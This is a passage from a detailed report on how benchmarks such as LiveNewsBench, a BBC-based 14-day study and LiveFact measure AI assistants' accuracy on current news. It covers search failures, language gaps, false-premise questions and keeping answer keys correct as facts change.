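This is only indirect evidence about news questions. Xu and colleagues mostly used passages in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which the models write repetitively, and they expect much less of this in languages with plenty of training text. LiveNewsBench's grader, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company as the question writer, but it only checks whether a short answer matches the key, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging a translation does.

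The best remedy is probably to have several models from different companies write the questions. Yuan and colleagues had models reword each other's questions and help correct each other's answers, and gave more weight to the less biased tests. The average correlation between scores on model-written tests and human-written ones rose from 0.655 to 0.833. An OKBench run with three question writers would still cost less than $15 if the other two models cost about as much as GPT-4.1.

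### Which countries' news gets in

An event can enter LiveNewsBench only if Wikipedia's editors list it on the site's current events pages. These pages are meant to cover events of international interest from all over the world, but the major language editions of Wikipedia pay more attention to events in richer countries than in poorer ones. In *Between News and History*, Gildersleve, Lambiotte and Yasseri (2022) studied the 7,919 events on the current events pages from December 2017 to November 2018. They grouped the related Wikipedia articles into topics and found strong geographical effects.

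The list of outlets narrows the selection further, since about 60 of its 95 entries are American. None is based in Africa, South America or Australia, and the only one from Latin America is *Mexico News Daily*. Zhang and colleagues wanted a range of political views as well as regions, so the list includes Breitbart and the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik alongside Reuters and the Associated Press. A false report from any outlet on the list could end up in the answer key, because the reviewers compared answers only with the source articles.

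OKBench has a similar slant. Of its 29 outlets, 7 cover technology, including *PC Gamer*, though the list also includes Al Jazeera, the *Times of India* and the *South China Morning Post*. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out local news, paywalled articles and anything not in English.

Some test makers reject local stories. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which describes forecasting questions made from news reports, lists being "too niche to a certain place or locality" among the reasons for removing a question. This is understandable, since few people elsewhere would care about the answer, but it would exclude the ferry vote in Port Ellery, which is the kind of thing a resident would ask an assistant about.

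These choices probably raise the scores, because search works best on events that many English-language outlets have covered. In the BBC study described earlier, GPT-5 with search did much worse on the Hindi questions than on those for the United States and Canada. A LiveNewsBench score mainly measures accuracy on international news that is widely covered in English, so a tester interested in accuracy on local Kenyan news would need questions from Kenyan sources.

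### Stories that are still developing

Zhang and colleagues tell GPT-5.1 to avoid facts that may change, such as the number of victims of an attack or the terms of a proposed ceasefire. They are working on a separate set of questions about such facts. Leaving them out makes the answer key much easier to maintain, but it also removes many of the stories people ask chatbots about, because the facts in the latest news are often still unsettled.

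The 14-day window has a similar effect. GPT-5.1 can use reports from up to 11 days after an event, by which time reporters have often corrected early errors, but someone who asks an assistant on the first evening gets an answer based on the first reports.

Some changing facts get into the test anyway. *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026), published in August by Braintrust, a company that makes evaluation tools, covers four models and 1,329 LiveNewsBench questions. With search from You.com, the models averaged 88.1% on sports and 74.6% on disasters and accidents, the lowest of any category. Braintrust says this is because disaster questions often ask for casualty figures and damage estimates that changed as the story developed. GPT-5.1 was supposed to avoid such facts. The average for politics and elections was almost as low, at 75.4%, so changing figures are probably not the only difficulty.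 Still, the low score for disasters suggests that accuracy on developing stories is lower than the overall score.

OKBench keeps such questions but dates them. One asks what share of GDP Keir Starmer had announced that Britain would spend on defence, as of 26 February 2025. The answer, 2.5%, remains correct for that date even if the government later changes its plans. But an assistant asked a month later may find a newer figure and give that instead, so it is best to ask such questions on the day they are written.

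### Has LiveNewsBench kept its schedule?

The set that Braintrust used at the end of August covered only events from May to December 2025, although quarterly releases should have made questions about early 2026 available by the summer. It had 612 questions for May to September and 171 for October, which almost exactly matches the release that Zhang and colleagues describe. For November and December it had 546 questions, compared with 340 in that release, perhaps because Braintrust counted the 200 reviewed questions twice.

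Braintrust may have picked an old release, but it wanted to test search on current events and so had good reason to use the newest one. In their summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues still call the test "regularly updated" but mention no new release. The team probably missed at least one of its quarterly updates.

As the questions have aged, some models have become able to answer many of them without search. With search off, GPT-5.6 Terra correctly answered 64% of the questions about May and 34% of those about December. Its score for November and December together was about 42%, roughly twice GPT-5.2's score on the reviewed questions from those months. GLM-5.2 got only 2.8% of the whole set right without search, so the questions are still new to some models.

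Across the four models, the gain from search fell by 8.2 points for every three months that the questions aged. A test that is six months out of date could therefore underestimate the gain by about 16 points. Part of the decline may be due to leakage, since the questions about May to September are in a training set that anyone can download.

Four releases a year would cost about $2,800 plus the reviewer's time, so money is unlikely to be the obstacle. But the weekly updates of RealTime QA and FreshQA also seem to have stopped, and each of these tests depended on one team to keep updating it. With OKBench, a tester can make a new set of questions on the day it is needed for about four dollars, but has to check the questions for stale facts and run every system on the same set to compare them.

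## Questioning live assistants on the same day's news

Search engines have had weeks to index reports of an event by the time anyone runs a LiveNewsBench question about it. Suzgun and colleagues tested assistants under harder conditions, using questions from BBC articles that were usually less than a day old.

### The 14-day test

Each day from 9 to 22 February 2026, a program collected the top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: US & Canada (in English), Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists write for each service, so the articles are not translations of one English feed. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote 25 questions a day for each service in that service's language, for a total of 2,100. Each question had five answer options and began with the day's date. Most asked for a small, concrete detail, such as the host city of the second round of peace talks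 between Ukraine and Russia.

The researchers aimed to ask each set of questions at about 3 p.m. local time in the region it came from. They questioned six assistants in parallel so that none could benefit from later reports. Each assistant used its own company's search tool. Together, they gave 12,600 answers.

These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Assistant | US & Canada | Afrique | Arabic | Hindi | Russian | Turkish | All |
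|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6 | 94.9 | 97.7 | 90.0 | 98.0 | 96.3 | 95.6 |
| Grok 4 | 96.9 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 | 98.0 | 95.7 | 95.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.0 | 94.3 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 90.6 | 92.6 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 | 88.6 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 75.4 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 74.3 | 72.0 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
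| Average | 91.3 | 88.9 | 89.2 | 79.3 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Gemini 3 Flash was wrong about once in 23 questions and GPT-5 about once in 7. The researchers included GPT-4o mini, a smaller and older model, for reference. Each service's score is based on 350 questions, so a gap of two or three points between two services could be due to chance.

Gemini 3 Flash came first on questions it had written itself. Its lead over Grok 4 was about a dozen questions out of 2,100, and the researchers warn against reading much into gaps that small. The lead comes entirely from the Hindi service. On the other five services combined, Grok 4 was ahead by a fraction of a point.

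All the assistants did better with answer options. In a one-day check in April, removing the options lowered accuracy by 16 to 17 points on average. The researchers had no human scores for comparison because they could not arrange for people to answer the same questions in time. The nearest figure is the 96.7% that the RealTime QA team scored using Google on weekly news quizzes, which were probably easier.

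### Why Hindi scores were lower

Every assistant did worst on Hindi, and GPT-4o mini's low score doesn't explain the gap. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that with that model excluded, the error rate was about 16% for Hindi and 5% to 8% for the other services.

The assistants wrote fluent Hindi and seemed to understand the questions. Suzgun and colleagues think the problem was search, which often returned an English page on the same subject with different details. For example, BBC Hindi had reported that 7% of the world's merchant seafarers are Indian. English-language shipping sources usually give 10% to 12%, and GPT-5 answered 10% when asked for the figure. Across all the Hindi questions, the assistants cited English Wikipedia more than any other site, at 3.1% of citations. Aaj Tak, the most cited outlet that publishes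 mainly in Hindi, had 2.2%.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the assistants also relied on English pages for Russian news, yet their accuracy on the Russian questions was normal, and two reached 98%. English Wikipedia and the *Guardian* together made up 5.4% of the citations for Russian questions, compared with 2.2% for RBC, the most cited Russian outlet. Either English reports of Russian news agree with the local ones more often, or Hindi pages are harder to find. The researchers suggest that search engines may index text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, less thoroughly and may fail to match Hindi names with their various spellings in Latin letters.

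BBC Hindi also ran more local, transport and education stories than the other services, and the assistants did worse on those topics in every language. Comparing scores within a topic narrowed the gap, but Hindi was still behind on education stories, for example. The researchers conclude that topics explain some of the gap and that language and indexing explain most of it.

All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have pushed the search results further towards English. A tester could check this by repeating the Hindi questions from a server in India. Translating the same questions into English would also change the language while keeping the stories the same. If the scores stayed low, the stories would be the cause.

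With search off, the assistants did about equally well on the Hindi and North American questions, so the Hindi questions were no harder to guess. The gap between the two sets appears only when search is on.

### What went wrong in the wrong answers

The six assistants gave 1,497 wrong answers. Three language models sorted each one into a category, and the majority decided.

| Category | Share of errors | What happened |
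|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | Search found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | The assistant used a source on the same subject with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | The assistant had the right information but gave a faulty reply |
| Inference override | 8.2% | The assistant put its own reasoning or earlier beliefs above what it had found |
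| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | It attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organization |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | It found the right source and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | It confused dates or used old information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | It dropped a word such as "proposed" |

The shares are approximate because all three models chose the same category for only 54.5% of the errors. For 9.4%, each model chose a different category, and the researchers settled those cases with a fixed order of priority.

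Retrieval failures were most common on very local details, such as incidents in a single village. An assistant can also go wrong by relying on a closely related report instead of the right one, as GPT-5 did with a question about the Moroccan floods of early 2026. On 17 February, it was asked how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the city of Ksar el-Kebir. BBC Arabic reported about 180,000. GPT-5 found reports of 50,000, probably from an earlier stage of the flood. That number was not among the answer options, so it chose 10,000.

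An answer counts as an error here if it differs from the BBC article, even if it is not false. The question about Indian seafarers did not mention the BBC, and 10% may be as good an answer as 7%. Some of the 32.7% therefore reflects disagreement between sources, and a user given the other figure was not necessarily misinformed.

Some wrong answers were formatting errors that had little to do with the news. On the question about India's foreign intelligence service, GPT-5 explained that the service belongs to the Cabinet Secretariat, which was option D, but submitted option A. Without the 137 errors of this kind, overall accuracy would have been about one point higher.

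Inference override accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and less than 10% of every other assistant's. One question, about a school shooting in British Columbia, was when a town councillor learned that his wife was safe. The BBC had reported that it was after 17:00. Gemini 3 Pro instead added the length of the lockdown, "more than two hours", to its start time and answered 15:30.

### Is search or reasoning the weak point?

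Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is search rather than reasoning, because retrieval failure and source divergence make up 71.5% of the errors. When an assistant found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, reach the opposite conclusion about two newer models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They collected questions with fast-changing answers from three existing tests and examined each failure in steps:

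1. They checked whether the search results contained the evidence needed for the answer. If not, a model judged whether the search query or the search engine was at fault.
2. They gave the model only the right evidence and asked again. If it still failed, they blamed its reading of the evidence.
3. If it succeeded, they put the other search results back in. If it now failed, they blamed distraction.

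Distraction was the most common problem. The models often had all the information they needed but relied on a page that was outdated or about something slightly different.

The studies disagree partly because they can label the same error differently. Suppose a search returns both the right report and a misleading one, and the assistant uses the misleading one. The BBC study can count this as source divergence, and so as a problem with search, but Hu and colleagues would count it as distraction. This happened with a BBC question about the budget of the Canadian television series *Heated Rivalry*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found two sources that put it at less than 5 million Canadian dollars per episode, which matched the answer key. It also found one that gave the same amount in American dollars, "about $3.6 million", but treated it as Canadian dollars and chose C$3.6 million.

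The questions differ too. Many of Hu and colleagues' questions come from SealQA, whose writers revised each one until leading models consistently failed. When an assistant fails a BBC question about a village accident, the cause is more likely to be that search found nothing. Assistants probably struggle more with search when a story is obscure, and more with choosing between sources when it has plenty of conflicting coverage.

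To tell these failures apart, a tester has to save everything the search returned that day, because an assistant may cite only the pages it used. Repeating the search a week later won't work because the results will have changed.

### Which publishers an assistant can read

Every question in the study came from a BBC article, but most of the assistants rarely cited the BBC. The study's web page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, lists the share of answers with a BBC link: 28.5% for Grok 4, 6.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, 4.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.2% for GPT-5, and none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o mini. The Gemini figures may be too low, because those models often cite Google redirect links, which hide the page's address.

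The BBC restricts automated access to its site through robots.txt, a file that most publishers use to tell programs which pages they may fetch. The file can't block a program, so the restriction works only if AI companies respect it. The BBC has also threatened legal action against Perplexity for using its articles without permission. An assistant whose developer respects the restriction has to find the same facts elsewhere.

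Grok 4's high rate may therefore be due to its developer, xAI, being less careful about such rules, rather than to better search. Suzgun and colleagues cite a report by DataDome, a company that sells protection against bots, in which one request for Grok to open a page led to 16 visits from 12 internet addresses, none labeled as coming from xAI. Stanford HAI adds that Grok and the BBC have no publicly known partnership.

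The three assistants that cited the BBC more than occasionally also had the three highest scores. This doesn't prove that access to the BBC raised their accuracy, because there were only six assistants and they differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.4% without ever citing the BBC, so most of the answers were available elsewhere. But access could easily account for the few points separating Claude from the leaders.

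Some publishers sell AI companies access to their articles. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, found no BBC sources in ChatGPT's answers about British news. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this absence to licensing agreements. An assistant's accuracy on one publisher's stories could change because a contract began or ended, even if the model stayed the same.

A test built on one publisher's articles therefore favours the assistants that can read that publisher. A fairer test would take questions from several publishers, including some that block AI companies and some that license their work to them, and report a score for each publisher. For local news, access is only part of the problem. According to *Web search in Latin America* (2026), language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

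Assistants that included links more often were not always more accurate. GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro did so in 84.7% and ranked third. There was no significant correlation between citation rate and accuracy, although with only six assistants, a correlation would have had to be nearly perfect to be significant.

### Questions that contain a mistake

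People often misremember the news they ask about. To test how assistants handle this, Suzgun and colleagues used questions about North American stories from four days and had Gemini 3 Flash add one false detail to each question. They also added a sixth answer option, such as "None of the above" or "Insufficient information to answer", and put 100 of these questions to four assistants.

One question was about Jesse Jackson, the American civil rights leader, who died in February 2026 at 84. In the altered version, it was his son, Jesse Jackson Jr., who had died at 84, and the assistant had to choose the son's birth name. The son is alive, so the correct choice was "None of the above". GPT-5 looked up the son's name, chose "Jesse Louis Jackson" and did not mention that the son was alive.

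The researchers also recorded how often each assistant flagged or corrected the false detail in its reasoning, whatever option it then chose.

| Assistant | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on altered questions | Flagged the false detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 19% | 36% |

Random guessing would score 16.7% on the altered questions, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance.

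The assistants often did only one of two things: flag the false detail or choose the right option. Claude flagged 78 false details but got only 46 questions right, so in at least 32 cases it flagged the mistake and still chose a wrong option. Grok 4 got 70 right and flagged 59, so at least 11 of its correct answers came without a flag. The researchers think these abilities are partly separate, and that Grok's search often found the right facts even when Grok had not detected that the question was misleading.

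Grok's lead may also come partly from the format of the test, which could reward caution. The paper also calls the score on altered questions an abstention rate, which suggests that the sixth option, "Insufficient information", was always correct. If so, an assistant could choose it just because it found no support for the other five, without realizing that the question was wrong. An assistant that chose it every time would score 100%. Adding the same option to the ordinary questions would show how often each assistant declines to answer when it shouldn't.

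The format may also have been unfair to Claude. In the Jackson question, option D was "Jesse Louis Burns", the father's real birth name. An assistant could point out that the son is alive, assume that the user meant the father, and choose D. That answer would tell the user what they wanted to know, but the test would mark it wrong. A low score with a high rate of flagging is therefore less worrying than it looks.

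GPT-5's result is harder to excuse because it did not point out 64 of the 100 errors. But all the altered questions were in English, and a single method was used to insert the errors. The researchers call the results suggestive and do not present them as a measure of everyday use.

### When an assistant does not search

An assistant can also go wrong by not searching the web. On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. When *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it some hours later, it replied that this had not happened. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center repeated the question on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The first answer was probably wrong because ChatGPT had not searched. The old training cutoff does not explain it, since OpenAI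 is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days.

Searching costs money and makes the user wait, so companies don't run a search for every question. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers*, studied how well five products select which questions to search for. They wrote 400 multiple-choice questions, half about details in news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025 and half about widely known facts, and recorded whether each product searched when it had the option.

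Many of the news questions contained a hint that the subject was recent, such as a year or the word "latest". These are the search rates with and without such a hint:

| Product | News, with a hint | News, no hint | Widely known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast told the two kinds of question apart well, but they skipped the search for about a fifth of the news questions that had no hint. Mistral Small rarely searched, but when it did, it was right 38 times out of 39. On the 152 news questions where it did not search, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, even though its search tool could have found the information.

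The researchers combine searching and accuracy in one score. Leaving out a part that depends on another model's judgement of the stated reasons, it is

score = share of news questions searched and answered correctly − share neither searched nor answered correctly

For GPT-5 mini this is 0.770 − 0.030 = 0.74, and for Mistral Small it is 0.199 − 0.576 = −0.38. A product that always searched and never found anything would score 0, well above Mistral Small, although it would answer no questions correctly. The plain search rate is easier to interpret.

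The study has serious faults, most of which the researchers report themselves. Their code marked every Gemini 2.5 Flash answer as searched, so they could not use its results. Claude 3.5 Haiku often seemed to search and then declined to answer, perhaps because the search results never reached the step that produced the final answer. The researchers instructed most products to search only for current or obscure information, but GPT-5 mini never received these instructions because of a programming error, so its search rate is not strictly comparable with the others. All five products are also old by now.

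Every question in the BBC study began with the date, a hint that probably made the assistants search more often than they would for someone who just types a question. Suppose an assistant gets 95% right when it searches and 57% when it does not (57% is about the average without search on the North American questions). If it skipped the search on a random fifth of the questions, its accuracy would fall to 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 57, or about 87%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because assistants are more likely to skip a search when they know the answer.

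A company's instructions also affect when its assistant searches. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) quotes one set that requires a model to search whenever it is "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current. The Claude app instructions that Suzgun and colleagues quote instead tell Claude to suggest turning on web search when it is unsure. The researchers ran their test through the companies' programming interfaces with search available, so someone who uses the app with search off could get much worse answers than the scores suggest. A tester who wants to measure what users get should use the app with its default settings, leave the date out of some questions, and record whether each answer involved a search.

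### Tests of newer models

No published test appears to measure how accurately the models of late 2026 answer questions about the same day's news. The February scores are the most recent, and developers have since replaced the models tested.

The closest later test is *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which has 3,135 prompts about politics. The team replaces about 500 of them each month. Two-thirds of the prompts are not tied to current events, and none has to be about that day's news. The team tested the model versions available on 10 May 2026, with search, and checked every factual claim in each answer. GPT-5.5 made at least one false claim in 8.9% of its answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 41.1% and Grok 4.3 in 42.9%.

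Grok fell from second in the BBC test to last in this one, while OpenAI's model rose from near the bottom to the top. The models tested here are newer, but the method may explain much of the change. Grok's answers averaged 19 claims and GPT-5.5's about 14, so Grok had more chances to make a mistake. The system that checked the claims also ran partly on GPT-5.5, so the model helped grade its own answers.

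In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines. These results look much better than those on altered BBC questions, but the tasks are different. Fact-checkers have often written about well-known propaganda, and an assistant can find their work, but they don't publish corrections for a user's own mix-up, such as confusing Jesse Jackson with his son.

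Suzgun and colleagues have released their code and data, so another team could run the same 14-day test on current models.

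## Keeping the answer key right while facts are still settling

News outlets often update their articles within hours, so an answer that matches a BBC report at 3 p.m. may be wrong by evening. How a tester should handle this depends on why the answer changed.

| What happens | Example | Was the first answer right? |
|---|---|---|
| A count grows | Reports of evacuations from the Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir go from 50,000 to 180,000 | Yes, at the time |
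| A news outlet corrects a mistake | Port Ellery's paper reports a 7–4 vote, then changes it to 6–5 | No |
| An official body revises a figure | A statistics office changes its estimate of last month's job growth | It was the official answer until the revision |
| Sources disagree | Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers according to BBC Hindi, and 10% to 12% according to shipping sources | Perhaps nobody can say |

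The right answer for a growing count changes over time, so the answer key should give a time as well as a number. A corrected report is different because the first answer was never true. If the Port Ellery paper had miscounted and the true number was six, the key's answer of seven would be wrong, and the assistant that took "six" from Monday's preview would be right by accident.

### How often published facts change

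The best evidence on how often this happens comes from saved copies of news articles. *NewsEdits* (Spangher, Ren and colleagues, 2022) collected 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles published between 2006 and 2021 by 22 American, British and Canadian outlets. The median article had two updates. At outlets known for breaking news, such as the Associated Press, the median time to an update was under two hours.

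Across all updates, editors changed 17.6% of sentences, added 6.8% and deleted 3.6%. Most of these changes don't affect any answer. To find those that might, the researchers used a program that picks out the events in a sentence, such as "injured" or "won". It found events in 43.5% of the changed sentences, and in 37.1% of those the events differed between the old and new versions. The events therefore changed in about 2.8% of all sentences at each update (0.176 × 0.435 × 0.371).

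That figure is rough because it includes pairs such as "meeting" and "talks", which differ only in wording, and misses changes such as a death toll going from 12 to 15 while the verb stays the same.

*NewsEdits 2.0* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, separates changes of fact from changes of style and background. The researchers paid journalists to label about 9,200 pairs of sentences, then trained a model to label millions more. By topic, changes of fact ranged from 1.6% of changes in business news to 6.4% in disaster news, with politics at 5.9% and elections at 5.1%. The shares for the whole collection are higher, at about 9% of edited sentences and 30% of added ones. None of these figures is precise, because the model often mislabels changes of fact. An added fact usually leaves earlier answers correct.

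If editors change 17.6% of sentences at each update and 9% of edits change a fact, then each update changes the facts in about 1.6% of sentences. Together, the two studies suggest the rate is 1.6% to 2.8%.

The rate is probably higher for test questions, because question writers look for recent events and exact numbers. Spangher and colleagues checked 100 sentences by hand for the 2024 study. Of the sentences whose facts later changed, half described a recent event and 28% contained a statistic, compared with 8% of the other sentences in each case. "There are no immediate reports of casualties" is typical of the sentences their model predicted would change.

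### One month's jobs figure, four answers

Official statistics change on a schedule. Each month the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates how many jobs the country gained or lost, and it then revises the estimate in each of the next two months as late replies arrive from employers. Once a year it also adjusts its figures to match tax records, which cover nearly every job. These are its figures for the change in June 2025:

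| Date of release | Change in jobs, June 2025 |
|---|---|
| 3 July 2025 | +147,000 |
| 1 August 2025 | +14,000 |
| 5 September 2025 | −13,000 |
| 11 February 2026 | −20,000 |

Calculated Risk's *June Employment Report* (2025), a post on an economics blog, gives the first figure, and the blog's *August Employment Report* (2025) gives the third. The second and fourth are in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' own releases, *The Employment Situation* (2025) and its February 2026 edition.

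"How many jobs did American employers add in June 2025?" was a good question in July, but it has had a false premise since September, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure to a loss. An assistant that answers "147,000" today is repeating a number that the bureau replaced after four weeks, although many news reports from July still give it.

The bureau called the August revision larger than normal, so June is an extreme case. But the figure for August 2025 also changed sign, from an initial gain of 22,000 to a loss of 26,000 and then of 70,000. The June figure may change again, since the February 2026 release reopened seasonally adjusted figures as far back as January 2021.

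The figures are uncertain even apart from revisions. According to the August release, a monthly change must be at least about 136,000 to be statistically significant. The first estimate for June was above that threshold and the later ones are far below it, so the survey can't show whether employment rose or fell that month. An answer key can therefore give a definite answer for the bureau's figure on any given day, but not for what actually happened to employment.

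### Choosing and dating the question

The easiest fix is to ask only about facts that won't change, as LiveNewsBench tries to do, but this requires the question writer to recognize which facts are stable.

Models used to be bad at predicting which facts in a news article would change. In their 2024 study, Spangher and colleagues asked GPT-4 which sentences in old versions of articles would later have their facts changed. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of changes it found with the share of its predictions that were right, was 15.4 out of 100. A model trained for the task reached 25.4 and a former journalist 41.2. Newer models may do better, but the journalist's score suggests that some changes are unpredictable. An instruction to avoid facts that may change will therefore let some through, as the casualty figures in LiveNewsBench show.

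Writing "as of" a date in the question, as OKBench does, lets a test include facts that change, but it has to be the right date. "As of June 2025" doesn't help with the jobs figure, because all four numbers are about June 2025. The question needs to give both the month and the release, as in "According to the report published on 1 August 2025, how did the number of jobs change in June?" The later revisions to −13,000 and −20,000 don't change the answer to that question.

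The drawback of this precision is that few people ask about a particular release, and months later such a question mainly tests whether the assistant can find an old document. Like OKBench's dated questions, it works best on the day the information comes out.

### Ranges, and the faults in the BBC key

Accepting a range deals with small differences. It would have helped in the BBC study, where Suzgun and colleagues found several answers in the key that were rounded too far or tied too closely to an article's wording:

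- One article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, which is about 4,023 km. The usual figure is 4,096 km, and the two numbers pointed to different answer options.
- One article said "about six million viewers", while a careful calculation gives 4.95 million.
- "Less than C$5m" in an article became exactly C$5m in the key.
- "More than 34%" became 34%.

The researchers kept these answers as written, so an assistant could lose the point for giving a more accurate one. They also list the conversion of 2,500 miles to 4,096 km among the assistants' errors, as a case of replacing the article's figure with a standard one, but the question is at least as much at fault. They describe the overall effect of such questions as limited but not negligible and plan a closer check.

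Four other answers in the key were plainly defective. Two questions had the same text under two letters, one had an answer that contradicted its own explanation, and one had leftover text from the question generator where the letter should have been. The researchers corrected these with a list of errata in their code. The six assistants gave 24 responses to these four questions, out of 12,600 in total, so the corrections could change overall accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

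A tolerance of 2% would accept both lengths of the border. It would be too narrow for the seafarers, which would need a range from 7% to 12%, and for the jobs figure, which would need a range from a loss of 20,000 to a gain of 147,000. Ranges that wide would accept out-of-date answers along with current ones. Ranges suit differences in rounding and measurement. A tester should set the tolerance before seeing any replies.

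When good sources disagree, the tester can name the source in the question or accept each well-supported answer, though dropping the question is often better. Adding "according to BBC Hindi" to the seafarer question would settle the answer, but it would also make the question a test of whether the assistant can read BBC Hindi.

### Giving credit for "not yet known"

Early in a story, the most accurate reply may be that nobody knows yet. A key that lists only definite answers marks that reply wrong and rewards a lucky guess. But giving credit for caution can reward an assistant that is cautious about everything.

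Spangher and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 in the 2024 study, giving it a sentence from an old version of an article and asking questions about it. In one example, the sentence said the White House was on lockdown, and the question was "Can I visit the White House right now?" The newer version said the lockdown had lasted about an hour, so the model should have declined to answer.

Without a warning, GPT-4 never declined to answer. When the prompt included a warning that some information might be out of date, GPT-4 declined 98.8% of the questions whose answers were likely to have changed, but also 30% of those whose answers were supposed to be stable. Its accuracy on the stable questions fell from 55.9% to 52.9%. Telling it how likely each sentence was to change worked better. It declined 95.9% of the questions likely to have changed but only 10.6% of the stable ones, and its accuracy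 on the stable questions rose to 59.4%.

*DuSE-Bench* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes types of caution. Each of its 1,000 tasks, some of them built on successive versions of BBC articles, calls for one of four responses: an answer, a request for clarification, a report that sources conflict, or a statement that the evidence is missing. The type of response is scored separately from its content, and systems that improved on content sometimes got worse at choosing the type. For news questions, separate scoring makes it possible to reward "the BBC says 7%, but shipping sources say 10% to 12%" without giving the same credit to "I'm not sure".

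### How LiveFact uses evidence from before and after an event

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the date of the evidence part of the test. Its first monthly set covers 737 events from the world section of Google News in November 2025. For each event, the researchers collected three batches of search results, ending three days before the headline's date, on that date, and three days after it. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote 4,392 claims about the events, roughly a third of them true, a third false and a third ambiguous.

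Xu and colleagues give a model a claim, background on the people and organizations in it, and one batch of evidence. The model labels the claim "real", "fake" or "ambiguous", and they compare this label with two answer keys. The final key has the eventual verdict, regardless of the evidence in the batch. The evidence key has the verdict a careful person could reach from that batch alone, so a true claim counts as "ambiguous" until there is enough evidence for it. Each claim went through at least three rounds of human review.

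These are the numbers of claims with each verdict in the evidence key:

| Evidence up to | Real | Fake | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days before | 346 | 348 | 3,698 |
| The headline date | 1,404 | 1,390 | 1,598 |
| 3 days after | 1,460 | 1,443 | 1,489 |

Xu and colleagues tested 18 models. The table shows the accuracy of six of them, in percent, along with the score for replying "ambiguous" every time:

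| Model | 3 days before, final key | 3 days before, evidence key | Headline date, evidence key | 3 days after, evidence key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6 | 80.7 | 76.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.9 | 68.4 | 78.5 | 80.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.3 | 66.7 | 79.5 | 82.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 71.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.9 | 23.7 | 66.9 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7 | 78.7 | 50.2 | 50.1 |
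| Always "ambiguous" | 33.5 | 84.2 | 36.4 | 33.9 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave definite verdicts on most claims before evidence was available. GPT-5.2 did so much less often and still did well once the evidence arrived. Llama 3.1 8B also looks careful in the early batch, but it got only half the claims right later, so part of its early score may come from choosing "ambiguous" too readily.

No model did better on the early batch than always answering "ambiguous" would. Xu and colleagues therefore also report a macro F1 score, which gives the three verdicts equal weight. On that measure, always answering "ambiguous" scores about 30%, and GPT-5.2 scores 64%, the highest of any model.

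The overall ranking depends on how much credit a test gives for caution. Xu and colleagues average 12 scores for each model, which puts Qwen3-235B first with 72.4% and GPT-5.2 fourth with 71.5%. Two of the 12 scores compare the early replies with the final key, which rewards a model for guessing the outcome. The researchers warn against reading those two as a measure of fact-checking. Without them, both models average 76.8%.

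LiveFact has limits as a guide to assistants. The models don't search, and their evidence consists of page titles, outlet names and dates instead of full articles, to respect copyright. The label "Ambiguous" also covers both claims that can't be settled yet and claims that can never be settled, such as one that China had delayed a spacecraft's docking to coincide with the evening television news. An assistant should answer "not yet known" to the first kind and "there is no evidence for this" to the second.

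### Revising the key and keeping every version

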